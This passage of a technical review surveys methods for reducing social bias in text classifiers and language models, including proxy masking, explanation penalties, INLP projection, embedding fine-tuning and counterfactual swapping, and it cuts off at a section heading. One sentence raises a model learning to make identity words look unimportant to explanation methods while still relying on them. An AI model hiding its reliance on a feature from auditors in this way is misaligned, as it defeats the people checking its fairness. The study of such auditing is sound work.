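D-BIAS had the smallest gap, but scrubbing achieved about three quarters of the same reduction and random masking about three fifths. Much of the gain therefore required no proxy detection. Random masking may help because a classifier that can't count on seeing any particular word has to spread its reliance over more of them. Going from scrubbing to D-BIAS reduced the gap by another 0.015 and cost 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. (INLP, a projection method, had a gap of 0.113 in an earlier study.)

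Panda and colleagues write that the biographies they used already had the names and pronouns blanked out. If so, it is unclear what the scrubbing condition in their comparison removed, or why it made such a difference.

Proxy detection mattered far more in classifying toxic comments. In the Wikipedia Talk data, "gay" occurs in 0.5% of all comments but 3% of toxic ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, BERT flagged essentially every harmless test sentence containing "gay" or "homosexual" as toxic. D-BIAS cut the false positive rate for "homosexual" to about 30%. For "gay", the paper gives 38% in one place and about 18% in another, a reduction of more than 60% either way. The average false positive rate across 50 identity words fell from 7.3% to 1.8% with D-BIAS, but was 7.7% with either scrubbing or random masking.

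Panda and colleagues appear to have masked identity words only in the training text, since error rates still differed widely between groups after scrubbing. The test sentences are identical except for their identity words, so masking those as well would have given every group the same error rate. Leaving them in makes the test harder, because the classifier has to treat sentences containing "gay" fairly.

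On real comments from the same website, D-BIAS reduced the average false positive rate from 3.6% to 1.7%, and the rate for "homosexual" from 8.2% to 3.5%. However, average accuracy on comments that mention a group fell from 90.7% to 89.8%. Since false positives and accuracy both fell, the classifier probably missed more toxic comments. One likely reason is that the top proxies for "gay" included slurs and words such as "die", "racist" and "sucks", so masking them hides abuse as well as the group.

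### Penalising reliance on identity words

Another approach keeps the words but trains the classifier to rely on them less. This makes sense for hate speech because the target is often part of what makes a comment hateful. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) show that BERT wrongly treated a *New York Times* sentence about ethnic violence in Africa and a racist post alike. Both contained the word "black". Removing identity words from a simpler classifier meant that it wrongly flagged fewer texts, but it also became worse at finding hate speech.

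They therefore measured how much each identity word affects the prediction. Let s(x) be the classifier's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate" on a text x. The importance of a word w is the average drop in s when the word is masked:

φ(w) = average of [s(x) − s(x without w)]

The average runs over versions of the text in which a language model has replaced the words near w with other plausible words. This isolates the effect of w itself from the effect of its combination with particular neighbours. Training then minimises

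L = L_task + α Σ φ(w)²

where L_task is the usual penalty for wrong answers, the sum covers the identity words in the text, and α sets the strength of the extra penalty. If masking "Muslim" lowers the score by 1.5 on average, the text adds 2.25α to the loss. The square means that pushing a text toward "not hate" costs as much as pushing it toward "hate".

Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on about 24,000 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, using a list of 25 identity words. They tested it on other Gab posts and on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contain those words. They assumed the articles were free of hate speech. In the table, F1 combines the share of hateful posts that the classifier finds with the share of posts it flags that are actually hateful, on a scale from 0 to 100.

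| | F1 on Gab | False positives on news |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 22.2% |
| Identity words removed | 63.4 | 10.2% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.5 | 16.8% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 66.7 | 9.9% |
| Weak penalty, neighbours not varied | 64.1 | 10.6% |

The strong penalty reduced false positives as much as removing the words did, and the classifier detected more of the hateful posts (69% against 60%). F1 typically varied by one to three points between training runs, so the penalty's effect on overall detection is too small to be sure of. The method in the last row penalises everything an identity word contributes, including its combination with the words around it, and its results were close to those of deleting the words. Varying the neighbours instead seems to let the classifier keep using "black" together with an insult while relying less on "black" alone.

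After training with the penalty, the classifier gave more weight to words such as "poisoned" and "infection", which often appear in dehumanising language. It also gave more weight to "stayed", "ought" and "alive", which suggests that it picked up new accidental patterns. Because the penalty covers only listed words, a proxy such as "mosque" can still influence the decision unless someone adds it to the list.

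### Choosing which words a prediction may use

*Controlling Bias Exposure for Fair Interpretable Predictions* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that learns which words reveal the group, so it doesn't need a list of them. The method builds on rationales, the parts of a text that are enough to make a prediction. One program selects words, and a second predicts the answer from those words alone.

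They first train such a pair to predict gender. If the selector picks a word with probability p, the word's "bias energy" is −log(1 − p). A word it picks 90% of the time has an energy of 2.3, while one it picks half the time has 0.7. They then train another pair to predict the occupation, which gives each word a "task energy" in the same way, and add a penalty for each word i:

D(i) = e_task(i) + e_bias(i) − A if e_bias(i) > A, and 0 otherwise

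A is a tolerance threshold. The gender selector stays fixed at this stage, so the model can reduce the penalty only by relying less on the revealing word. The pressure to do so is therefore the same for every word above the threshold, however strongly it reveals gender. The model can still use a revealing word if the occupation would be much harder to predict without it.

On the biographies, the TPR gap measure fell from 0.184 to 0.054 and accuracy from 81.3% to 79.6%. That gap is smaller than D-BIAS's, but the two results aren't directly comparable because He and colleagues used a different kind of network and started from text in which gender was almost perfectly predictable. Scrubbing alone might therefore have achieved some of their improvement. They also checked for remaining gender information with a classifier they had trained beforehand. A new classifier trained on the selected words,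 like the ones De-Arteaga and colleagues used, might have found more.

The method did not clearly help with generating text. When GPT-2 continued prompts about people of four racial groups, a classifier identified the race with an accuracy of 0.62 both with and without the method.

### Whether explanations can reveal unfair predictions

These methods assume that if a classifier relies heavily on an identity word, its prediction is probably unfair. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested this for hate speech with 16 ways of measuring each word's influence. They used two BERT-type classifiers and three chatbot models with three to eight billion parameters. Their measure of unfairness for a text x is

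U(x) = |f(x) − average f(x′)|

where f is the probability of the label the model chose for the original text, and the average covers copies in which another group replaces the one mentioned.

The better measures of influence identified unfair predictions. The half of Qwen3-4B's predictions that relied most on racial words had an average unfairness of 5.0 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for the rest. When asked to identify biased predictions itself, the model flagged only 86 of 4,000, and these were less unfair than the others. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did better than Qwen3-4B but worse than the measures of influence.

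Some of this success comes from the test's design. One way to measure a word's influence is to remove it and see how the prediction changes, and U measures the effect of replacing it with another group's word, so the two should agree fairly often. The test also provides little information about proxy words, which remain in the text when the identity word changes.

Explanations were a poor guide for choosing the fairest of several models. Developers got better results by swapping the groups in a few hundred labelled texts and measuring U directly, which often required fewer resources. Wang and colleagues suggest that debiasing can change how much influence an explanation method attributes to a word, which makes the scores hard to compare across models.

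Explanations were more useful as a training penalty. The penalty consistently reduced differences between groups in how often a classifier missed hate speech, usually with little loss of accuracy. Other fairness measures improved only in some cases. The researchers chose the penalty's strength separately for each fairness measure, so a single model may not achieve all the improvements.

A model could also learn to make identity words look unimportant while still using them. Wang and colleagues checked for this by searching for unfair predictions in the treated BERT models. They could still find these predictions by removing words and by using some methods that measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's vector. Methods based on attention (the weights a model gives to different words as it processes a text) became much less reliable, especially if the training penalty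 had also used attention. An auditor should therefore avoid relying on the measure the developer used in the training penalty.

### Words the decision needs

Some words that reveal a group are also good evidence of a person's occupation. Suppose that half of 1,000 biographies are about women, and that "husband" and "midwife" each occur in 20 biographies, 19 of which are about women. Both words have an nPMI of 0.16 with female pronouns, so any threshold that masks one also masks the other. Yet "midwife" names the person's occupation, while "husband" is irrelevant to it. In Panda and colleagues' data, "software" occurred more often with men, but masking it would make software engineers harder to recognise.

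He et al. give the example "He is a congressman and he is good at singing." If the classifier can't use "congressman", it may label the man a singer. Their method can keep such a word when the text offers no good substitute. When the text does offer one, as in a biography that mentions teaching at a university, the classifier doesn't need the word "professor".

A better way to find proxies would be to look for words that reveal gender among people in the same occupation. Male and female midwives probably both use "midwife", but "husband" would still be more common among the women. De-Arteaga and colleagues found their proxies in a sample balanced for occupation, which may be why the top five include no job titles. Balancing can't settle every case, though. If female surgeons are more likely than male surgeons to operate on children, "paediatric" reveals something about gender even within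 the occupation, but it also describes relevant experience.

Letting the training data decide which words are necessary is also risky, because a biased word can look useful if the labels or the choice of comments are skewed. The toxicity classifier built by He and colleagues kept "homosexuals" as evidence in a comment about which refugees countries accept. They consider this fair because the word often appears in homophobic comments, but the same pattern led BERT to flag harmless sentences about gay people.

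Names are easy to hide when they have their own field on a form, but harder to find in the middle of a text, where "Grace" and "Christian" can also be ordinary words. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed only first names, but a surname can still suggest ethnicity. Counting doesn't help much with rare names. A woman's name that occurs once in the 1,000 biographies above has an nPMI of 0.10, lower than "husband", although it may identify her gender with near certainty. Replacing every name with the same blank can also make it impossible to tell who did what, so it is safer to give each person a consistent label, such as "Person A".

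Sometimes the group matters to the decision. A deaf applicant may ask for a sign-language interpreter at the interview, and a pregnant patient may ask a chatbot whether a medicine is safe. Masking "deaf" or "pregnant" would prevent the system from giving the right help. In the hiring case, the employer could send the request to the person arranging the interview and hide it from the program that scores the candidates. In the medical case, the word "pregnant" has to stay in the question because the answer depends on it.

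### Dialect

When dialect reveals a group, there may be no particular word to mask. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compares texts in African American English with versions in Standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The paper adapts a sociolinguistic technique in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. In the paper's version, a language model reads one of the texts and predicts something about its writer, without any mention of race.

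Researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid" and with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. When the defendant had been found guilty of murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English users and 22.8% of Standard American English users.

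GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback, described African Americans much more favourably than GPT-3 did when the prompt named them, but its negative associations with the dialect didn't change significantly. Larger models understood the dialect better but had stronger negative associations with it.

The researchers examined eight features of the dialect, including "ain't", "finna" (about to) and "be" for habitual actions. Each feature triggered the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features triggered stronger stereotypes. Masking only "finna" would therefore leave the other signals in place. Some features are omissions, such as the missing "is" in "she working" and the missing "-s" in "he walk", so there is nothing to mask.

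Later studies found similar biases in newer models. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on seven dialects. The models had to match two writers to options such as psychiatrist and farmworker, and they tended to give dialect writers the stereotypical option. Telling the models that someone wrote in a dialect produced more bias than showing them text in it. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, also found that naming African American English made the bias worse. Hofmann and colleagues had found the opposite for explicit mentions of race, perhaps because developers train models to avoid insulting racial groups but pay less attention to dialects.

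Kondapally and colleagues had three models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. As in the hiring audits, the format affected the results, and the differences were larger overall when the two versions appeared together. They then fine-tuned models to give both versions the same score, a remedy that works on whole texts instead of individual words. This reduced the average difference when the models read one tweet at a time, but didn't consistently reduce it in side-by-side comparisons.

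The effects can also be small. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) measured how likely ten open models were to use words such as "unstable" or "messy" for tenants, neighbours and roommates. Negative words were on average about 17% more likely after African American English, and 13% more likely after Nigerian Pidgin, than after Standard American English. These differences were only modestly larger than those produced by trivial details, such as whether the person liked red or blue. For Nigerian Pidgin, opposites such as "loud" and "quiet" both became more likely, so some of the effect may come from unfamiliar text rather than a stereotype. The study measured word probabilities, not housing decisions.

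A developer could translate every text into standard English before the model reads it. That would remove most of the dialect but could introduce errors and would change how people present themselves. Models already tend to make a similar change when they write. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models tended to continue African American English text in Standard American English, and grammar was the strongest trigger. Adjusting the models' internal vectors while they ran changed this preference more than prompting or fine-tuning did.

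## Changing word representations and next-word probabilities

Masking changes the text that a model reads. Developers can also change the vectors the model computes from that text, or the probabilities it gives to the next word. Changing only the unwanted part is difficult. In the earlier example of the man performing surgery, the goal is to remove the link from "man" to "doctor" while keeping the link from "surgery" to "doctor", but the model has merged both words into a single vector by the time it predicts the next word.

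### Removing a gender direction

One approach looks for the part of a vector that represents gender. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) traces it to 2016 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on older models that give each word a single vector. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) recounts that in those vectors, "man" was to "computer programmer" as "woman" was to "homemaker".

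Subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" leaves mostly what distinguishes the two words. Other pairs, such as "man" and "woman", give slightly different results, and a statistical method called principal component analysis finds the direction that the differences have most in common. A word's position along this direction is its bias score. Projection then removes that component. *FairLangProc* (2025), which describes a software package for fairness methods, gives a formula that for a single direction becomes

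h′ = h − (h · v) v

Here h is the original vector, v is the bias direction scaled to length 1, and h · v is how far h extends along v.

Suppose that each vector has only two numbers, one for gender (positive for male) and one for medicine. The context's vector is (1, 2) when it contains "man" and (−1, 2) when it contains "woman". The vector for "doctor" is (0.5, 1.5), and the vector for "nurse" is (−0.5, 1). If "doctor" and "nurse" are the only candidates for the next word, the model gives "doctor" the following probabilities.

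| | "The man performing surgery is a" | "The woman performing surgery is a" |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 88% | 50% |
| After removing (1, 0) | 73% | 73% |
| After removing (0.8, 0.6) | 45% | 39% |

Removing the pure gender direction, (1, 0), gives both contexts the same result, and "surgery" still makes "doctor" the more likely word. A developer might instead get the direction (0.8, 0.6), which points partly toward medicine, from text in which most surgeons are men. Removing this direction shrinks the difference between men and women from 38 points to 6, but makes "nurse" the more likely word for both. Someone who only compared the two contexts would count this as a success.

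Liang and colleagues use two kinds of measure. One compares the model's predictions for the two texts in a counterfactual pair, and the other checks whether the model still gives a high probability to the actual next word in natural text.

### Repeating the projection

A single direction seldom captures everything. *Is She Even Relevant?* cites an argument from 2020 that information about gender occupies hundreds of directions. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), developed by Ravfogel and colleagues, removes them one after another. It trains a simple classifier to predict the group from the vectors, removes the direction that the classifier used, and trains a new classifier on what remains. *IndicFairFace* (2026), which applies the method to models that link images and text, writes each removal as multiplication by

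P = I − ŵŵᵀ

where ŵ is the classifier's direction, scaled to length 1, and I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. Multiplying all the matrices together gives one matrix that performs every removal at once. With two equally common groups, the process stops when a new classifier is right only about 50% of the time.

Accuracy at the level of chance shows only that this type of classifier can no longer find the group. INLP uses linear classifiers, which separate groups with a flat boundary, so a more flexible classifier might still find it. Chand and colleagues also cite Gonen and Goldberg, who found that removing a bias direction tends to leave biased words clustered together. For example, "nurse", "receptionist" and "hairdresser" could all score zero for gender and still be close to one another.

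Every round can also remove useful information. Liang and colleagues ran 80 rounds for gender on GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 numbers. Their classifier had three classes, so each round could remove up to three directions, for a maximum of 240. They acknowledge that they could not find training sentences that differed only in the group. For religion, nearly half of the natural sentences they collected contained the word "church".

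### Correcting each word as the model writes

Removing all those directions made GPT-2 write badly. Its scores for different words lie close together, so a small change in the context vector could make rare, irrelevant words likely. Liang and colleagues therefore used a five-step method that combines the original and debiased predictions, with a weight that depends on which words the model is choosing from.

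1. Build a bias direction from ten gender pairs, such as "mother" and "father", or six religious triples, such as "synagogue", "church" and "mosque". Rank the vocabulary by projection onto it and keep the top 500 words as the bias-sensitive tokens, S.
2. Train classifiers to recognise the group from whole and partial sentences, and use INLP to obtain the matrix P.
3. Each time the model is about to write a word, take its likeliest candidates and keep those that are also in S. Call this set V′.
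4. Calculate a weight, α, from the probability p(w) and bias score q(w) of each word in V′.
5. Mix the original distribution, p, with the debiased one, p̂.

The debiased distribution uses the ordinary next-word formula with the context vector f(c) replaced by P f(c):

p̂(w | c) = exp(e(w) · P f(c)) / Σ exp(e(v) · P f(c))

The weight and the final probability are

α = Σ p(w) q(w) / Σ p(w), summed over the words in V′

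p_new(w) = α p̂(w) + (1 − α) p(w)

Suppose V′ contains two words, "nurse", with a probability of 0.2 and a bias score of 0.9, and "manager", with a probability of 0.1 and a bias score of 0.3. Then α is (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) / (0.2 + 0.1), or 0.7. If the projection lowers the probability of "nurse" from 0.2 to 0.1, its final probability is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.13. The same α applies to every word in the vocabulary, including words that are not sensitive.

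Mixing also restores part of the bias. Suppose "doctor" originally has a probability of 0.30 after "man" and 0.10 after "woman", and full projection gives 0.20 in both cases. With α at 0.7, the mixed probabilities are 0.23 and 0.17, so 30% of the gap remains.

Liang and colleagues intend α to be large when many of the likely words are sensitive, but their formula calculates an average bias score, so the correction can be strong even when sensitive words are unlikely and there is little to correct. For example, if "nurse" and "manager" had probabilities of only 0.02 and 0.01, α would still be 0.7, although other words would have 97% of the probability.

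### What the method achieved on GPT-2

Liang and colleagues tested the method on the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table shows its scores on StereoSet, where the ideal stereotype score is 50 and the ideal language score is 100.

| | Stereotype score | Language score |
|---|---|---|
| Religion: original GPT-2 | 58.0 | 88.5 |
| Religion: full projection | 50.2 | 86.6 |
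| Religion: mixed distributions | 50.0 | 88.6 |
| Gender: original GPT-2 | 62.7 | 93.3 |
| Gender: mixed distributions | 60.6 | 91.7 |

For religion, full projection removed the measured bias just as well as mixing did, but mixing preserved the language score. The result depended on the settings, since training P for 30 epochs instead of 15 left the stereotype score at 54.6. It may also rest on few examples. The part of StereoSet that Chand and colleagues used has only 78 items on religion, so eight points are about six items.

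Five annotators who read the model's sentences saw much less improvement. They rated text about religious groups from 1 to 5, and the average fairness rating rose only from 3.93 to 4.00, about 7% of the way to a perfect rating. The difference in fairness between matching sentences about different groups fell more, from 0.74 to 0.59. The annotators judged what the model wrote, and a model can be neutral between StereoSet's prepared options but still write something offensive.

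The reduction in gender bias also depended on the prompt. A classifier scored how negatively the generated sentences portrayed men and women. The difference between the two scores fell from 0.160 to 0.003 for prompts about how others respect a person, but only from 0.084 to 0.034 for prompts about occupations.

### What automatic detection finds

The ranking in the first step is meant to find stereotyped words that nobody thought to list, and it does find some, including "terrorists" for Islam and "seductress" for women. But a projection score, like a count of how often words occur together, measures association rather than unfairness, so the top words for women also include "pregnant" and "breastfeeding", and those for Judaism include "rabbinical" and several spellings of "Hanukkah". Annotators judged 32% of the top 100 words for Islam to be severely negative. Treating the rest as equally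 suspect could make it harder for a model to write about Ramadan or a mosque.

The quality of the list depends on which vectors produce it. Liang and colleagues got better results from GloVe, an older set of single-word vectors, than from GPT-2's own vectors. With GPT-2's vectors, the words closest to the male end included "the", "in" and a comma, and the list for Islam included "protein" and "aircraft". However, GPT-2 splits many words into pieces that have no GloVe vector.

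Detecting the group in a whole sentence was harder still. When Liang and colleagues trained their classifier only on templates such as "The man was known for", it classified 91.4% of templates correctly but only 53.6% of natural contexts. Random guessing among three equally common classes would be right 33% of the time. The classifier had mostly learned what the templates looked like. Adding natural sentences and fragments to the training data raised accuracy on natural contexts to 63.7%.

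Some of the remaining errors may come from the word list, because Liang and colleagues used it to collect and label the natural sentences. The list treats "drummer" and "tackle" as male words, so a sentence about a drummer could be labeled male even if the drummer was a woman. INLP can remove only the group information its classifiers detect, so it leaves some behind when a classifier often misses the group in ordinary text.

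### Fine-tuning the vectors of single words

Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, build the correction into the model by fine-tuning it. They start with two lists, one of gender words such as "she" and "man", and one of target words that should be neutral, such as "doctor" and "nurse". In BERT and similar models, the vector for "doctor" changes with the sentence and from layer to layer. The training penalty for bias in a layer is

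L_bias = Σ (v(a) · E(t, x))²

where E(t, x) is the vector for target word t in sentence x, and v(a) is the average vector for gender word a. If the product for "nurse" and "she" is 0.5, it adds 0.25 to the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two vectors are at right angles. Another penalty, L_reg, grows with the distance between the old and new vectors in sentences that contain gender words, so that "she" keeps its meaning. The model minimises 0.2 L_bias + 0.8 L_reg.

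Kaneko and Bollegala applied the bias penalty either to the target word's vector alone or to every word in the sentence. The single-word version worked better, especially when it covered all layers. The table shows the single-word version's results on three versions of the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which extends the Word Embedding Association Test to sentences. Ability is the average score on five language tasks, and the last column gives the results when they replaced the two lists with words chosen randomly from them.

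| | SEAT tests with significant bias | Ability | Ability with random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2 → 2 | 75.8 → 74.9 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa | 3 → 1 | 80.6 → 68.7 | 66.5 |
| ALBERT | 2 → 0 | 79.2 → 67.5 | 66.7 |
| DistilBERT | 2 → 1 | 70.9 → 71.5 | 71.6 |
| ELECTRA | 1 → 0 | 72.0 → 73.6 | 72.6 |

The number of significant results fell from 10 to 4, but RoBERTa and ALBERT lost about 12 points of ability. They lost slightly more with the random lists, so the fine-tuning procedure probably caused the loss, not the removal of gender. Kaneko and Bollegala note that SEAT can reveal bias but cannot show that a model has none.

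They also tested whether BERT wrongly infers a person's gender from an occupation. The average probability it assigned to the correct answer, that the sentence doesn't indicate the person's gender, rose from 82.3% to 87.8%. With random word lists it rose to 85.8%, so nearly two thirds of the gain did not depend on choosing the right words.

Phrases such as "mathematical theory" or "dance art" can also carry stereotypes. In *General Phrase Debiaser*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 624 phrases from Wikipedia links and fine-tuned BERT-type models to give them similar probabilities for men and women. BERT's average SEAT score fell from 0.35 to 0.12, where 0 means no measured association. They report a better result than Kaneko and Bollegala's, but their comparison figures match the weaker version of Kaneko and Bollegala's method, which penalises every word.

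### Debiasing without naming groups

The penalty L_reg protects sentences that contain gender words, but debiasing has to change the representations of occupation words such as "doctor". In *The Elephant in the Room*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025) call these neutral words because they ought to be neutral between groups. They found that this approach weakened the model on subjects other than gender. After Kaneko and Bollegala's procedure, the StereoSet language score of BERT-large was still 84.9 on gender items, but its overall score had dropped from 84.4 to 70.6, which a developer who checked only the gender items would have missed.

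Guo and colleagues limited how far the vectors in sentences with neutral words may move. They used a limit instead of adding a third penalty to the sum because the vectors have to move to remove bias but stay in place to preserve meaning. With the limit, the overall language score fell only to 79.3, with almost the same reduction in bias.

They also studied a version that names no group, an idea Omrani and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses a theory from social psychology, the stereotype content model, which describes stereotypes by how warm and how competent people think a group is. Training separates "nurse" from words such as "friendly", "cold", "intelligent" and "stupid", instead of from "she" and "he". If a model links nurses to women partly because it associates both with warmth, weakening the link between nurses and warmth should also weaken the one between nurses and women.

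| BERT-large | Gender stereotype score | Overall stereotype score | Overall language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2 | 58.8 | 84.4 |
| Neutral words separated from gender words | 60.0 | 54.0 | 79.3 |
| Neutral words separated from warmth and competence words | 61.1 | 55.6 | 84.3 |

The version without group names removed less bias but preserved almost all of the language score. It barely lowered the stereotype score for religion, from 59.9 to 59.3. When Guo and colleagues dropped the neutral words most closely tied to religion, the score instead rose to 60.9. The method therefore still needs someone to list the words stereotyped for each group, even though it doesn't name the groups. The word lists also need checking, because the published ones count "dependent" as competent and "independent" as incompetent, which looks like an accidental swap.

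Guo and colleagues also tried a newer next-word model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, but only with gender words. The gender stereotype score fell from 71.8 to 60.8, and the overall language score fell from 93.3 to 87.3. It is not yet known whether the version without group names works on such models.

### What carried over to larger models

Researchers still use projection. *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (2025) applies INLP to the last hidden layer of an eight-billion-parameter model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies projection to reward models, which score responses during post-training, and finds each direction by subtracting the average vector of one set of examples from that of another. Both papers change the vectors directly, without mixing two distributions as Liang and colleagues do.

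Projection did poorly in the clearest test on larger models. Chand and colleagues took ten models with one to seven billion parameters and built gender directions from pairs such as "He is" and "She is", along with similar directions for race, religion and profession. They then projected these directions out while the models ran. This lowered the StereoSet stereotype score for the intended group in 35% of 40 runs when applied to one layer, and in 42.5% when applied to the last five. They counted any decrease as a success, even though random changes would lower the score about half the time. The very short phrases used to build the directions may partly explain the poor results, since Liang and colleagues had already found that what a classifier learns from templates carries over poorly to natural text.

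Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, change the model's weights instead. For sentences such as "Alice explained the vision as best she could", they calculate how training would adjust each weight if the right word were "she" and if it were "he". The difference between the two adjustments isolates gender. They train a small network to reduce this difference to a single number and to convert that number back into changes to the weights. They got their best results by combining this method with INLP, but they tested only BERT-type models.

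*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) also searches for words automatically, but uses the model's own predictions to do so. It inserts candidate words into sentences such as "The gender of this gentle person is" and selects those that make the model's prediction most lopsided. For Llama 3.1, the top words for gender included "nurturing" and "cheerleader". The search still doesn't separate stereotypes from associations that follow from a word's meaning. The top words for religion included "evangelical", which correctly indicates a Christian.

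They then look for the numbers, or neurons, in the model's last internal vector that contribute most to the lopsided answers, and set those neurons to a constant value. The method has two versions, one in which the model predicts the group from a stereotyped word and one in which it predicts stereotyped words from the group. The table compares both with an older neuron method, IG², on Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters. The WinoBias gap is the difference in probability between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers.

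| | StereoSet gender: stereotype score | StereoSet gender: language score | WinoBias gap | Probability of irrelevant WinoBias answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.4 | 97.7 | 91.4 | 0% |
| IG² | 44.7 | 66.4 | 0.25 | 13.4% |
| Neurons found by predicting the group | 69.6 | 97.7 | 18.7 | 0% |
| Neurons found by predicting the word | 67.5 | 98.4 | 3.0 | 0% |

IG² has the smallest WinoBias gap because it damaged the model. Lin and colleagues point out that a model that can no longer use language answers randomly about every group and so shows almost no bias. Their own versions preserved the language score, but a substantial preference for stereotypes remained on StereoSet even where the WinoBias gap had nearly disappeared.

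BBQ is closer to the example of the man performing surgery because it tests whether a model avoids guessing from a person's group while still using relevant evidence. On questions without enough information, Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 54.5% to 74.5% with the neurons found by predicting the word. On questions whose text gives the answer, its accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 89.0%. Self-debiasing, a prompting method, reached 87.7% on the questions without enough information but fell to 73.0% on those with an answer.

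## Training on text with the groups swapped

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) changes a model's training text rather than its vectors. Developers copy the text, swap the references to groups in the copy, and train on both versions. Even if "he is an engineer" is more common than "she is an engineer" in the original text, the two are equally common in the combined text. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) credits the method to Lu and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018 with a list of 124 word pairs such as "man" and "woman".

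### Swapping word pairs

The basic algorithm has five steps.

1. List pairs of words that differ only in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father".
2. Search each training text for words on the list.
3. Replace each of these words with its partner.
4. Add the new text to the original (augmentation) or put it in the original's place (substitution).
5. Train the model as usual. If the texts have labels, such as a person's occupation, the new text keeps the original's label.

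The third step requires some grammar. "She told her patient that the results worried her" should become "He told his patient that the results worried him". The possessive "her" becomes "his", and the object "her" becomes "him". A program that has only one replacement for each word will write either "him patient" or "worried his". Lu and colleagues avoided this by using software that identifies each word's part of speech. The reverse swap has a similar problem, since "his" becomes "her" in "his book" but "hers" in "the book was his".

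The grammar doesn't show whether the doctor or the patient was worried. This ambiguity doesn't matter if the program swaps every gendered word, because both people change gender. A program that changes only the doctor's gender has to determine whom the last "her" refers to.

Swapping works because it balances the counts that the model learns from. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 sentences beginning "The surgeon said that" continue with "he" and 20 with "she". The copy has 20 with "he" and 80 with "she", so the combined text has 100 of each, and the model gets its lowest average penalty by giving each pronoun 50%. If q is the original share of "he", the combined share is

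½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

This holds for any value of q, as long as the words before the pronoun stay the same. In "The woman said that she", both gendered words change together, so the model can still learn that "she" goes with "woman". Training on the copy alone would reverse the imbalance, with "she" following "surgeon" 80% of the time.

Augmentation doubles the amount of text and gives it odd statistics, such as almost every word occurring an even number of times. Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore proposed counterfactual data substitution, which swaps the words in each document with a probability of 50% and keeps only one version. They make the choice once per document so that a person's gender doesn't change partway through. This makes the balance only approximate. If the 100 surgeon sentences come from different documents, the number with "he" will typically be within about five of 50,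 but a phrase that occurs in only one document will still appear with only one gender.

### Names

If a program swaps pronouns but not names, "Elizabeth said she was tired" becomes "Elizabeth said he was tired". Lu and colleagues prevented this by leaving gendered words alone when they refer to a named person. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that this can strengthen a bias. If a text about Tom calls him a powerful executive and uses "he", the program's copy is identical to the original, so the training data contains the same association twice.

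They also swapped names. Using US Social Security records, they took the 2,500 most common names for each gender and paired each with a name of the other gender that was about as common and as specific to one gender. Specificity matters because many men and women are called Taylor, so replacing "John" with "Taylor" might not change the apparent gender. Frequency matters because if "James" became "Sybil", a much rarer name, most of the texts mentioning Sybil would originally have been about men, and "Sybil" would become a new sign of a male context.

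Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested the method on older models that give each word a single vector. The table shows how strongly the vectors linked men with mathematics and women with art, on a scale where 0 means no association.

| | News articles | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| Word pairs swapped, copies added | 0.67 | 1.58 |
| Words and names swapped in about half the documents | −0.19 | 1.05 |
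| Original text, with projection | −0.73 | 1.05 |

On Wikipedia, swapping word pairs alone barely helped. Swapping names as well helped more, although a clear association remained. Swapping names also did little to weaken the association of men with careers and women with family, which fell only from 1.74 to 1.45 in the news articles, even though that test uses first names to represent gender.

Projection did slightly better on these tests but lost useful information about gender. In the news vectors, it got 27.1% of analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece" wrong, compared with 9.3% for the untreated vectors. The swapped versions made fewer mistakes than the untreated ones.

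Swapping names also reduced the tendency of stereotyped words to stay close to one another, which remains after projection. Hall Maudslay and colleagues sorted the 1,000 most gendered words into clusters and measured how well the clusters matched the words' original gender. Substitution with names reduced the match by 58% for news and 39% for Wikipedia, compared with 11% and 1% for projection with the same names. But a classifier could still recover the original gender of 88.9% of the words in the Wikipedia vectors.

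Another option is anonymisation, which replaces each name with a placeholder during training. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) objects that names still appear in the text a system processes after training, so it can still use their gender associations. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they removed pronouns only from the training text. Name swapping instead trains the model on both "John" and a woman's name in the same context, which pushes it towards treating the two names alike.

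### Languages with grammatical gender

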